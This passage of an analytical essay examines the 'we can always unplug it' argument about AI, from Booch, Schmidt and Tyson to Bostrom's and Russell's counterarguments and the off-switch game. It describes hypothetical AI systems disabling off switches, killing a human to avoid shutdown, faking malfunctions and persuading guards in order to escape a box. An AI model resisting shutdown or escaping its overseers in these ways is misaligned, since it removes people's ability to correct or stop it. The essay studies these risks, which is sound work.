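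Obama also didn't say who the "somebody" was. When Dadich asked where the centre of AI research should be, Ito answered that most of the "billion-dollar labs" were in business, so the person closest to the cord would have been a company's employee rather than a public official. In the same discussion, Obama complained that "our confidence in collective action has been chipped away" while explaining why the country spent too little on basic research. Stopping an AI that several companies or countries were running would take the same kind of confidence.

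Obama's joke relied on an off switch, but he was mainly worried about people who wouldn't want to turn their AI off. If a hostile group uses AI to attack a stock exchange or a missile system, the group owns the computers and will want to keep them running. The defenders can disconnect their own systems, but that may be what the attackers want.

### Booch and "we can always unplug them"

The most carefully prepared of these statements is *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, a talk Booch gave at a TED event organised by IBM in November 2016. He was IBM's chief scientist for software engineering and had helped create the Unified Modeling Language, a standard way to diagram a program's design. He was replying to Bostrom, Musk and Hawking, whom he called brilliant but "fundamentally wrong".

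Booch said that he had once worked on a design for a computer to assist a crew on the way to Mars. It would have resembled HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but without the urge to kill. He had concluded that building such a machine was a hard but solvable engineering problem, and he speaks with the same professional confidence throughout the talk.

His main argument was that engineers pass on human values when they teach these systems by example, as they increasingly do, instead of programming them. In his example, someone who wants an AI legal assistant will train it on a body of law, which will also give it the sense of mercy and justice that is part of that law. He would trust such a system as much as a well-trained person, or more.

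Booch's view improves on that of Samuel, who thought people had to understand intelligence before they could build it. Booch accepts that nobody writes out the rules, and he relies on the examples for safety. But a system can learn things from examples that its teachers didn't intend. At the 2018 debate, Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, imagined investigators asking a self-driving car why it hit a cyclist and learning that swerving would have woken the passenger. The designers did want passengers to sleep undisturbed, but they had failed to teach the car that a cyclist's life matters far more.

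Booch then argued that a criminal or terrorist was unlikely to build a dangerous AI, because training one takes far more resources than one person has. He added that such a system, unlike a virus, wouldn't turn up in a million places at the push of a button. It would be much larger, and people would see it coming. He gave reasons for two of the five assumptions that most of the other speakers took for granted, namely that people will notice in time and that they can reach every copy. His reasons were good in 2016 and still apply to training the largest models, but not to someone who steals or downloads the weights of a model that another organisation has trained.

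He next argued that "super knowing is very different than super doing". HAL endangered the crew only because it controlled every part of the ship, he said, and a superintelligence would need similar control over the whole world. He said that nobody was building machines that direct the tides or command people, and that if one did exist, it would have to compete with human economies for resources. He then joked "don't tell Siri this", referring to Apple's voice assistant, and added the line that people remember, "we can always unplug them".

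The distinction between knowing and doing is sound, and it supports keeping powerful AI away from power grids and weapons. It becomes less reassuring as customers connect AI to more of their equipment. The point about resources could also support the opposite conclusion, since competitors for the same electricity and chips have a reason to obstruct each other.

HAL is a poor example for Booch's argument, as *Colossus* was for Nye's. In the film, two astronauts agree in private to disconnect HAL if it proves unreliable. HAL reads their lips and starts killing the crew. The off switch works in a sense, because the surviving astronaut shuts HAL down, but by then everyone else on board is dead.

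Booch's claim is broader than the others because he said "always" and was talking about superintelligence. Big Think attributed the word to Nye, who didn't say it, and Schmidt spoke only about the current state of the earth. Booch's claim depends on all five assumptions holding for machines that nobody has yet built. He doesn't discuss whether such a machine might stop people from unplugging it, or whether they would accept the consequences of doing so. But the plug was a joke at the end of a longer argument, and someone could reject it and still find the rest persuasive. Booch went on to call worrying about superintelligence a "dangerous distraction" from problems that computing had already created, such as what a society should do when it needs less human labour.

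### Greiner and the returns department

Helen Greiner, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, relied on customers and courts rather than the off switch. At the 2018 debate, according to the American Museum of Natural History, Tyson asked her about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. She said the laws were too abstract to program, and that business would take care of the problem. She argued that robots "are not going to hurt people" because owners would scrap or return a harmful one, or "someone's going to be sued". She later said of her company's robot vacuum cleaner, the Roomba, that "if it gets uppity, you just give it a whack".

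Greiner's version works well for the products she had in mind. The worst accident her designers could imagine was a Roomba dragging embers out of a fireplace and setting a house on fire. When a company sells millions of similar machines and the failures are small, it can use each complaint to fix the rest. This works only if people survive the first failure and can trace its cause, so it offers little protection against the kind of disaster Bostrom described. Greiner didn't claim otherwise. She expected machines to equal and surpass people eventually, but only after several inventions whose timing nobody could predict, and she told the audience they didn't need to worry about general AI "yet".

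She had seen premature alarm before. After Joy's essay appeared in 2000, newspapers called iRobot to ask what kind of human robots it was building. The company was working on the Roomba but couldn't tell them that.

One of her stories is relevant to whether people are always willing to switch a machine off. Marines who used iRobot's military robots brought in a wrecked one for repair and refused a replacement. They had named it Scooby-Doo and taken it on more than 18 missions. Other soldiers had held burials for theirs. These were simple remote-controlled machines that nobody believed could think. If people can become so attached to them, some will probably hesitate to switch off a system that talks like a friend and asks to stay on.

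An audience member then asked whether it would be murder to pull the plug on a thinking machine that was trying to kill you. The physicist Max Tegmark answered that the police are already allowed to stop a human attacker. This settles the case of an open attack, but it helps less when the operators only suspect the machine, which is when an off switch would be most useful.

Greiner, Schmidt and Booch all worked for companies that built robots or AI. Tegmark complained on stage that people from companies always said in these debates that everything would be fine. Their salaries may have influenced all three, but Nye and Obama had no such stake and gave similar answers.

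The last column of the table lists the assumptions on which each statement leans most heavily.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Assumptions relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nye | 8 February 2015 (broadcast) | Machines need people to "shovel the coal" | People can still act; they bear the cost; they act together |
| Nye | 2016 | People can unplug a computer that decides to kill | People notice in time; reach every copy; can still act |
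| Schmidt | June 2016 | People would notice and turn off the computers; an AI that escapes is "a movie", given the current state of the world | People notice in time; reach every copy; act together |
| Obama | 12 October 2016 (published) | As a joke: keep somebody near the power cord | People notice in time; reach every copy |
| Booch | November 2016 | "We can always unplug them" | All five, for any future AI |
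| Tyson | Before 13 February 2018, when he recalled it | He would unplug an unruly AI or shoot it | People reach every copy; nothing prevents them or talks them out of it |
| Greiner | 13 February 2018 | Owners scrap or return harmful robots, or somebody sues | People notice in time; bear the cost |

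## How critics answered, and what the sceptics replied

Bostrom had answered the off-switch reply more than a year before Schmidt and Booch used it. In a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), he imagined giving an AI the goal of making people smile. A weak AI would amuse its users, but a superintelligent one might find that it could do better by taking control of the world and sticking electrodes into people's faces. Bostrom called this a cartoon example and expected listeners to object that we'd just shut the computer off.

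He answered that people may have come to depend on the system, and asked where the off switch to the internet is. He also asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals hadn't "flicked the off switch to humanity", when they "certainly had reasons".

### The internet and the Neanderthals

People built the internet and own and power every part of it, yet nobody could easily turn it off. Thousands of organisations run pieces of it, and a shutdown would harm hospitals and banks within minutes. Parts of it can be shut off, however. In January 2011 the Egyptian government disconnected almost the whole country for about five days by giving orders to a few internet providers, while the rest of the world stayed online. Bostrom's example illustrates well how much people can depend on a system and how hard it is to reach every part of one that many people run. It doesn't show whether a machine would resist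 being turned off, because the internet doesn't try to stay on.

Bostrom's question about Neanderthals concerns resistance. He remarked that people have an off switch too, and pretended to choke. Chimpanzees are about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, but their fate depends much more on our actions than on theirs. He said this was because we are an "intelligent adversary" that anticipates threats and plans around them, and he expected a superintelligence to be much better at that than we are.

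This answers Tyson's shotgun argument well. A chimpanzee can kill a person, and some Neanderthals presumably did. But neither species could stop a whole population of humans who were spread over a large area and could plan. Similarly, one person with a gun could not stop a program running in the cloud.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Neanderthals didn't build human beings, test them before releasing them, or control their food supply, whereas AI companies can do the equivalent with their systems. No one knows whether Neanderthals saw our ancestors as a threat. Researchers still disagree about why they died out, and most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA, so the two groups were not simply enemies. The analogy fits a late stage, when an AI already has many copies and its own supplies, but it is no guide to how likely an AI is to get that far.

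Bostrom also considered confining the AI. He doubted that a secure software environment would hold a superintelligence, since human hackers find bugs all the time. If its keepers unplugged the network cable, it might talk an employee into helping, as hackers regularly do by pretending to be from the IT department. It might also fake a malfunction so that programmers would open it up, or offer the blueprint of a useful device with a hidden side effect, which is close to Vinge's "helpful advice". These were conjectures about a machine that nobody had built. Bostrom concluded that such an AI would get out sooner or later, so people had to make one that shared their values, and he was fairly optimistic that they could.

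A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Nick Bostrom's TED talk on Superintelligence is now online* thought Bostrom had left out a more important point, that even a perfect box protects nobody if terrorists build and release another dangerous AI. Someone else replied that boxing a superintelligence would be extremely unsafe even if only one team in the world could make one. Both are right. The off-switch argument assumes that everyone acts together, when the terrorists would not, and that nothing prevents people from using the switch, when the boxed machine would prevent them.

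### Fetching the coffee

One sceptical argument is that a computer, unlike the animals Neanderthals met, has no survival instinct and so no reason to be anyone's adversary. Critics answer that it would still have a reason to preserve itself, because a machine needs to stay on to reach almost any goal. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises his point that a robot may be completely indifferent between life and death and still have to avoid death.

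Russell, a co-author of that paper, gave the argument its best-known form, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, and expanded on it in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The book carried weight partly because Russell wrote it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called it proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about, and noted that the previous standard work, *Superintelligence*, was by a philosophy professor.

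Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), quotes the passage about coffee, which has three steps:

1. A machine has the goal of fetching the coffee.
2. If it is intelligent enough, it understands that it will fail if someone switches it off first.
3. So it acquires a further goal, disabling the off switch.

Russell thought the same would happen with curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi, and with "more or less any definite objective".

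The third step does not follow from the first two alone. The machine must also be able to affect the switch, and disabling it must be worth the trouble. A robot that expects no interference for the next five minutes gains almost nothing by disabling the switch. The machine must also choose its actions by how well they serve its goal, which is true of a planning program but not of a pocket calculator. Finally, shutdown must hinder that goal. Conitzer draws attention to the words "more or less" for this reason, since a machine whose goal is to be off has no reason to guard its switch. But the argument does show that leaving out a survival instinct does not guarantee that a machine will let people switch it off.

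Russell applied this to "we can always just switch it off" in an article for *IEEE Spectrum* based on a chapter of the book. He wrote that a superintelligent machine "will already have thought of that possibility and taken steps to prevent it", and that people could no more just switch it off than they could beat AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. He had made the same point in a 2016 *Scientific American* article, where he complained that people talk about switching off superintelligent machines as if the machines were too stupid to think of it.

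Russell's comparison with AlphaGo accounts for the machine's ability to respond, which the off-switch reply leaves out. But AlphaGo's moves on the Go board could not affect its power supply. The comparison holds only for a machine that can affect its own power supply, and its owners have some control over whether it can.

Real life is also much harder to plan for than Go. Russell gave some of the reasons in a debate with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (Future of Life Institute, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, 2020). A Go player sees the whole board, knows all the rules, and chooses from a couple of hundred legal moves each turn in a game that lasts a couple of hundred moves. A person has about 600 muscles and makes plans that last for years. Russell expected researchers to solve these problems one after another, so they reassured him only for the time being.

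### Why a machine might not want to survive

LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the opposing case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They argued that people expect a clever machine to seek power because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, but AI never went through that process, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

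They cited other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance at all. LeCun and Zador concluded that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They worried more about AI weapons and job losses, and thought that even in a world war between robot armies, humans would still command the robots.

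Pinker had made a similar case in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and seize cattle. He added that a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

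These replies are persuasive against anyone who thinks intelligence brings a lust for power, but they don't answer Omohundro and Russell, who agree that intelligence doesn't determine goals and build their argument on that point. If a machine can have any goal, it can have a badly chosen one, and staying on would help it reach that goal. The animal comparisons don't help much either, because an orangutan with no wish to rule the forest will still run from a leopard. A machine could likewise resist being switched off without wanting power.

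In the 2020 debate, Pinker called it fallacious to argue that an AI would preserve itself as a means to its goals. He said that his iPhone takes no steps to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run down, and that nobody would buy a phone that whined and disobeyed as it lost power. He also cited bees, which die when they sting because evolution has programmed them to protect the colony.

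The phone doesn't make plans to achieve anything, so it isn't a counterexample. His remark about buyers is better, because companies have a reason to remove resistance that customers can see. The bee is a counterexample to the claim that every goal-directed system protects itself. But a bee gives up its life to defend the hive, and an AI with many copies might similarly let people switch off one of them and still protect the rest.

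Pinker also argued that an AI would remain a "brain in a vat" without human cooperation. In Popular Science he quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagined a superintelligent AI that designs a faster chip but still needs somebody to manufacture it, in a factory that uses enormous amounts of energy and materials from all over the world. This is a more careful version of Nye's argument about coal. It is a good reason to doubt that an AI could become vastly more powerful overnight, but people often cooperate with strangers for money, and an AI could start with the chips that already exist.

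Pinker also imagined a malevolent "Doomsday Computer" that nobody could tamper with, and advised, "Don't build one." This is sensible advice, but it relies on everybody following it and doesn't show that people could switch such a machine off. At the time he knew of no projects to build a general AI, although the founders of DeepMind had been openly pursuing it since 2010.

Pinker's most ambitious argument is that stories about badly chosen goals are self-refuting. They require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but can't understand what its makers meant. He holds that working out what a person intends is part of intelligence.

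The part about engineers is somewhat persuasive, because companies do test their products. The part about the AI conflicts with his own principle that being smart is not the same as wanting something. A machine could understand exactly what its makers intended and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Russell made this point against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing that a machine may well know that its plan causes problems for people, but those problems are "none of its concern".

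In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay inspired by Wiener, Pinker observed that governments jailed and guillotined dissenters in the age of quill pens, while today the most technologically advanced countries tend to be the freest. He inferred that norms and laws matter far more than machines, and that an open society will notice the harm a technology does and correct it. Russell replied to an earlier version of this argument that a culture of safety consists of people who point out how things could fail. On that view, somebody who answers a warning by citing the culture of safety is asking people to stop doing what that culture depends on. Pinker's history is also of limited use here, because none of the technologies in it could act to stop people from correcting it.

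Pinker worried that clever people would waste their efforts on remote dangers. In the 2020 debate, he asked whether we should also prepare for "toxic killer gerbils" if a tiny probability of extinction justifies any expense. Russell answered that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding billions of them, somebody ought to ask whether it was a good idea.

### The argument under LeCun's post

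When LeCun shared his article on Facebook, several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. A LessWrong user preserved their exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

A commenter called Elliot Olds began by saying that LeCun had never addressed the idea that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist a shutdown, because a shutdown would interfere with making money. Russell then described a toy world in which a robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human in this world has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the robot will press the button without hatred, desire for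 power or any built-in survival instinct.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off. The robot will deliver the coffee 99% of the time if it leaves the human alone and every time if it presses the button, so pressing the button is better by the only standard it has.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, asked LeCun what he made of this. LeCun was already annoyed that Russell had, as he saw it, called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*. He said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people are smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave five replies:

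1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to stay on, and people can turn it off.
2. Only unbelievably stupid people would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the goal when the machine misbehaved.
4. Any machine is open to physical attack, and the attacker needn't be clever. A virus can kill a person.
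5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first reply is correct for the coffee example but not for Olds's, because nobody ever finishes making as much money as possible. Many of the jobs companies would like to give to AI, such as running a network, have no natural end either. The fourth reply restates the off-switch reply and needs the same assumptions. LeCun gave no evidence for "always" in the fifth reply, and the people who build the second machine also have to give it the right goal.

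Zador questioned whether killing the human was the best plan. He said that unless the robot was all-powerful, other people might retaliate or send in "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robots. An all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch without hurting anyone. Russell replied that pressing the button was the best plan in the world he had defined. He also found Zador's suggestions terrifying, since a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the things he wanted to avoid.

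Russell's and Zador's calculations were both correct. If pressing the button brings a 5% risk that somebody else stops the robot, its chance of success falls to 95%, and it does better to leave the human alone. Russell had proved that a harmless goal can lead to dangerous behaviour, and Zador had pointed out that it doesn't have to. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, later complained that nobody in the thread had asked the important question of how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a machine learns to do it.

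LeCun compared safeguards to brakes. Cars without brakes would kill people, but he saw no reason anyone would be stupid enough to leave them out. He added that subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. The desire for money is a possible counterexample, since nobody is born with it but many people spend forty years working for money.

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a robot able to kill without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute replied that there are too many such caveats to write down, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right. Russell said people build machines with the wrong goals "all the time", such as social media programs that maximise clicks.

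LeCun answered that Facebook had noticed this problem and dealt with it. The company had stopped maximising clicks several years before, stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before, and taken steps against clickbait. He said mistakes would happen, as they had with early jetliners that lost their wings, and people would correct them. He expected correcting mistakes to be much easier with machines than with people or companies, because engineers could change a machine's goals directly.

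Russell thought this supported his argument. LeCun had said that only very stupid people would put the wrong goal into a super-powerful machine, yet Facebook's engineers had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. Russell granted that they had fortunately been able to reset it. But he assumed that it still pursued some fixed goal, and said that "we cannot switch it off" because it belonged to a corporation that maximises profit.

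The Facebook case is the best evidence in the exchange. It supports LeCun's claim that people notice bad goals and change them, but it also shows that competent people can run a very widely used system on a bad goal for years. Facebook's program did nothing to stop its engineers from changing it, so the case doesn't show whether correction would still work on a machine that could interfere. In another conversation that the Future of Life Institute published, Russell argued that resetting machines works while they are stupid, but that giving the wrong goal to machines more intelligent than us would set up a chess match that we wouldn't win.

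LeCun then said he thought everyone could accept that nobody can predict all the consequences of a goal, so people must be able to update it and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought the disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose goal was "(somehow) un-modifiable". Russell's argument about the coffee suggests how that could happen. A machine has the same reason to resist a new goal as a shutdown, since either would leave its present goal unmet.

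They also disagreed about timing. LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that nobody had a good design for one, so they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell answered that a machine that pursued a fixed goal very well would be a problem, and that they could see this without knowing how it would work. LeCun's description was fair in 2019, but like Schmidt's "currently", it is now out of date, because companies have since put AI agents to work on long tasks.

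Bengio, who had tried to keep the peace, suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem and that Russell would not. If failure meant the death of everyone alive in 2019, the remaining 0.1% risk would mean more than seven million expected deaths. Pinker's objection to infinitesimal risks doesn't apply to a risk of that size. Bengio also worried that some person or company might release a dangerous AI out of greed, even if the technical problem had a solution. He thought that as machines and companies grew more powerful, people would have less time to react to a mistake.

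### The off-switch game

Russell wanted to stop giving machines fixed goals altogether. His 2020 lecture slides instead describe a robot that aims to satisfy human preferences, is uncertain what they are, and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had tested this idea four years earlier in about the simplest model possible.

In the off-switch game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can tell a person its plan and wait for them to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, but it isn't sure whether the action is good.

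Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the robot instead waits for a person who always judges rightly, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot gains 3.2 by leaving its switch alone, which is the expected harm that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

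Real people make mistakes. If the person judges correctly with probability *p*, the good action goes ahead with probability 0.6*p* and the bad one with probability 0.4(1 − *p*). Deferring is then worth 6*p* − 3.2(1 − *p*), or 9.2*p* − 3.2, which is more than 2.8 only if *p* is above about 0.65. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 1.4, and the robot does better to ignore the switch. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch.

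A robot that is certain of its goal has nothing to learn from the person. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10*p*, which is never more and is less if the person might make a mistake. If it is sure that the action is worth −8, it can switch itself off without asking. A robot that is almost certain is in nearly the same position:

| What the robot believes | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | How often the person must be right for deferring to be better |
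|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −8 | 2.8 | 6 | More than about 65% of the time |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −8 | 9.82 | 9.9 | More than about 99.2% of the time |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 10 | Deferring is never better |

These figures depend on the robot's beliefs, which can be wrong. A robot that is mistakenly certain a disastrous action is worth +10 will go ahead with it, unless it trusts the person completely.

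Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve. If the curve has mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the person's decision to allow an action responds to the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring becomes more attractive as the robot becomes less certain, if the person's decisions respond to what is actually good. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the switch went off at random.

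Designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no information about what people want is useless. In the paper's simulations, adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the robot more likely to defer but less valuable to its owner, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. This gives companies a commercial reason to build more confident robots.

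Two other papers from the period take different approaches. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues called an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down without working against them. They looked for a way to change a machine's goal so that it would accept a shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this approach achieved was a machine that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, and so has no reason to keep the switch working. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong's "big red button" paper, dealt with learning. A robot whose operators keep stopping it near a staircase might learn to avoid the stairs or the operators. Orseau and Armstrong showed that if the frequency of interruptions stays within certain limits, some learning methods still learn the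 behaviour that would have been best without interruptions. Their result is about keeping interruptions from distorting what the machine learns, whereas the off-switch game is about whether the machine would want to allow them.

Later researchers have questioned the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original paper's bell curve and its formula for human error typically unrealistic. It works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the decision depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players who can't see everything. Even a perfectly rational person can make the wrong decision if they lack a fact that the robot has, which has the same effect as lowering *p* in the example.

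Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only by waiting to see whether the person presses the switch. A robot with another way to find out might disable the switch, collect the information, and then decide for itself. The game also ends after one decision, while a real machine would keep learning about its owner and might become more certain, and so less likely to defer, over time.

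Conitzer notes that even if a machine always deferred to people, they would still have to judge well whether to shut it down, and then act on that judgement when they might be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits.

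## Speakers who changed position and speakers who did not, 2018 to mid-2026

Nye, Schmidt, Obama and Booch all gave their off-switch replies before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and millions of people began talking to a computer that gave sensible answers. Someone who had dismissed AI risk in 2016 could then conclude that AI was more capable than they had thought, that dangerous systems would arrive sooner, or that the off switch was less reliable. Schmidt changed his mind mostly about the timing, while Tyson had already changed his mind about the switch before ChatGPT existed.

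### Schmidt's hand on the plug

In December 2024, Schmidt gave an interview to George Stephanopoulos of ABC News, having just published *Genesis*, a book about AI written with former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie. Quartz reports that he described people eventually telling a computer to "learn everything and do everything", which he called a dangerous point. According to Futurism, he then said that "when the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it".

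In Stockholm in 2016, Schmidt mentioned turning off the computers as a reason not to worry. By 2024 he saw it as an emergency measure that somebody had to prepare. His earlier reassurance had rested on the state of the world at the time, and he now expected that computers would soon be running on their own and "deciding what they want to do."

Stephanopoulos asked whether such a system could counter an attempt to unplug it. Schmidt replied that "in theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug", which described what people should do but didn't answer the question. He no longer dismissed an AI that evades its pursuers as "a movie", but he still didn't explain how people would win.

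Schmidt's reply is almost word for word Obama's joke about the power cord, but Schmidt wasn't joking. He said more than Obama about who should be in charge, arguing that technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions" and that society needed a consensus about guardrails. He addressed who should write the rules, but not who would be on hand at any hour to unplug the system.

It's also unclear when that person should pull the plug. Schmidt's rule is to do it "when the system can self-improve," but that ability may arrive by degrees. On Tyson's podcast, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said a former colleague had told him about a system that watches itself solve a problem and then changes its own code to be more efficient next time (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). Hinton called this the beginning of the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster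 and faster. Somebody following Schmidt's rule might have unplugged that system or decided that a small gain in efficiency didn't count.

Competition makes the decision to unplug harder. In the same ABC interview, Schmidt said it was "crucial that America wins this race", particularly against China, and he worried that a company in a hurry might skip steps in safety testing. But a country that unplugs its best system just as the system starts to improve itself gives up the race when a lead is worth most. Schmidt later joked that shareholder value is destroyed when all humans are dead. He's right, but a company that suspends its best product accepts a certain loss to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

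Schmidt also proposed that AI should police AI, since "humans will not be able to". This is more modest than LeCun's idea of a second machine that would always defeat the first, because a monitoring AI only has to raise the alarm. But if people can't police AI themselves, the person who can unplug one AI depends on another to tell them when to do it. Developers train both by similar methods, so the monitoring AI may have the same blind spots as the system it monitors.

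In 2025 Schmidt went further. Al-Sibai's *Former Google CEO Warns That AI Is About to Escape Human Control* reports that Schmidt, speaking at a summit his think tank co-hosted, predicted human-level AI within three to five years. He said that once AI could improve itself and plan, it wouldn't "have to listen to us anymore". He also mentioned superintelligence within six years, but attributed that date to what he jokingly called the "San Francisco consensus", meaning beliefs held only by people who live there.

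The headline is stronger than the quotation. A machine that doesn't have to listen might listen anyway, and people can unplug it whether or not it listens. So the remark is compatible with what Schmidt said on ABC. But it implies that a shutdown command, which the machine has to carry out itself, would be a poor substitute for control over the electricity.

### Schmidt on stage in 2026

Schmidt sounded calmer at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, which Tyson moderated on 17 March. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was also on the panel. Schmidt objected that Soares's story "presumes some discoveries that have not occurred yet", and said that today's systems don't set their own objectives. He still considered self-improvement a red line, and thought humanity would have to decide at that point what to allow.

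He also said there was "plenty of evidence" that a superintelligence "can be contained", though he gave none. This goes beyond anything he said in Stockholm, because it is about whether people could control a system he defined as more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

Schmidt said that companies can't test their present systems for everything, so a newly released model will do something wrong, and they correct it fairly quickly. Soares replied that this is fine while the models are "a lot dumber than the humans". He compared AI companies to engineers who want to build a nuclear power plant in your town and say that one team is trying to find out what is going on inside it, while another is measuring whether it is currently exploding.

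Latanya Sweeney, a professor of technology and government at Harvard, doubted that the method worked well even for simpler software. Facebook had promised to fix an advertising system that showed some groups worse housing offers. A few months later, her students found that the fix was worse than the original, even though the system wasn't resisting anyone. If outsiders have to find such faults and the first repair can make them worse, a company may need several attempts. It might not get them with a more dangerous system.

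Schmidt's most reassuring remark about an off switch was that by 2030 everyone would have an AI assistant under their own control, and "you can turn it off if you don't like it". Like Greiner's advice to whack a misbehaving Roomba, this is reasonable for a household device, but it doesn't show whether the system that the company runs in its data centre could be turned off.

The American Museum of Natural History's transcript attributes several lines to Schmidt that are plainly Soares's, so Schmidt quotes taken from it need checking. In one of these lines, the speaker recalls people telling him for years that nobody would be dumb enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet. Attributing that line to Schmidt would make it look as if he had completely changed his mind.

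Schmidt had once helped write a more precise rule. Under Obama he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group that included Tyson. On stage, Schmidt said the board's guidelines required any automation of lethal force to have prior testing, limits on how long and over what area it operated, and a human overseer who knew in advance what would happen. Unlike a person ready to pull the plug, a time limit stops the system even if nobody notices a problem. But when Tyson asked Hinton about enemies who adopt no such safeguards, Hinton agreed that they would gain a timing advantage. He doubted that the American military still insisted on a human decision for every killing.

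### What persuaded Tyson

According to the American Museum of Natural History's transcript, Tyson said at the end of the 2018 debate that he had changed his mind because "an A.I. person" had said on Harris's podcast that the AI "gets out of the box every time". Harris's episode with Yudkowsky, *AI* (2018), had come out a week earlier, on 6 February. "Every time" is an exaggeration if it refers to Yudkowsky's role-playing games, because two of his five gatekeepers kept him in the box.

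Tyson then asked himself how a machine could get out, and decided that if it understood what he felt, wanted and needed, it could make an argument that would convince him to let it out. He compared himself to a chimpanzee in a group that suspects a trap and agrees that nobody should enter a certain room. People then toss in a banana, which the chimp had never imagined they would do, and catch him when he goes in after it.

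The analogy makes the good point that a guard who can't think of any argument that would make him open the box may just be worse at thinking of arguments than the machine is. But nobody can test a claim about tricks people can't imagine, and the analogy relies on the unproven assumption that such a trick exists. People also know that bananas tempt chimps because they have watched chimps eat. An AI would need similar knowledge of its guards, although one that has learned from a vast amount of human writing would have a good start.

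Tyson didn't become an alarmist. After telling his story in 2018, he said "Yes, we're all going to die", and then "No", which got a laugh. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* reports that in a 2023 keynote at the Rev 4 conference, he dismissed the idea of mechanised AI overlords dominating the world. He wanted some checks and balances on AI, but complained that when the heads of AI companies say we should fear it, "we presume they understand what they're talking about".

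He could consistently believe that a superintelligent machine would escape from its box and that nobody was about to build one, so this may not be a return to his old position. InformationWeek doesn't report him saying anything about unplugging.
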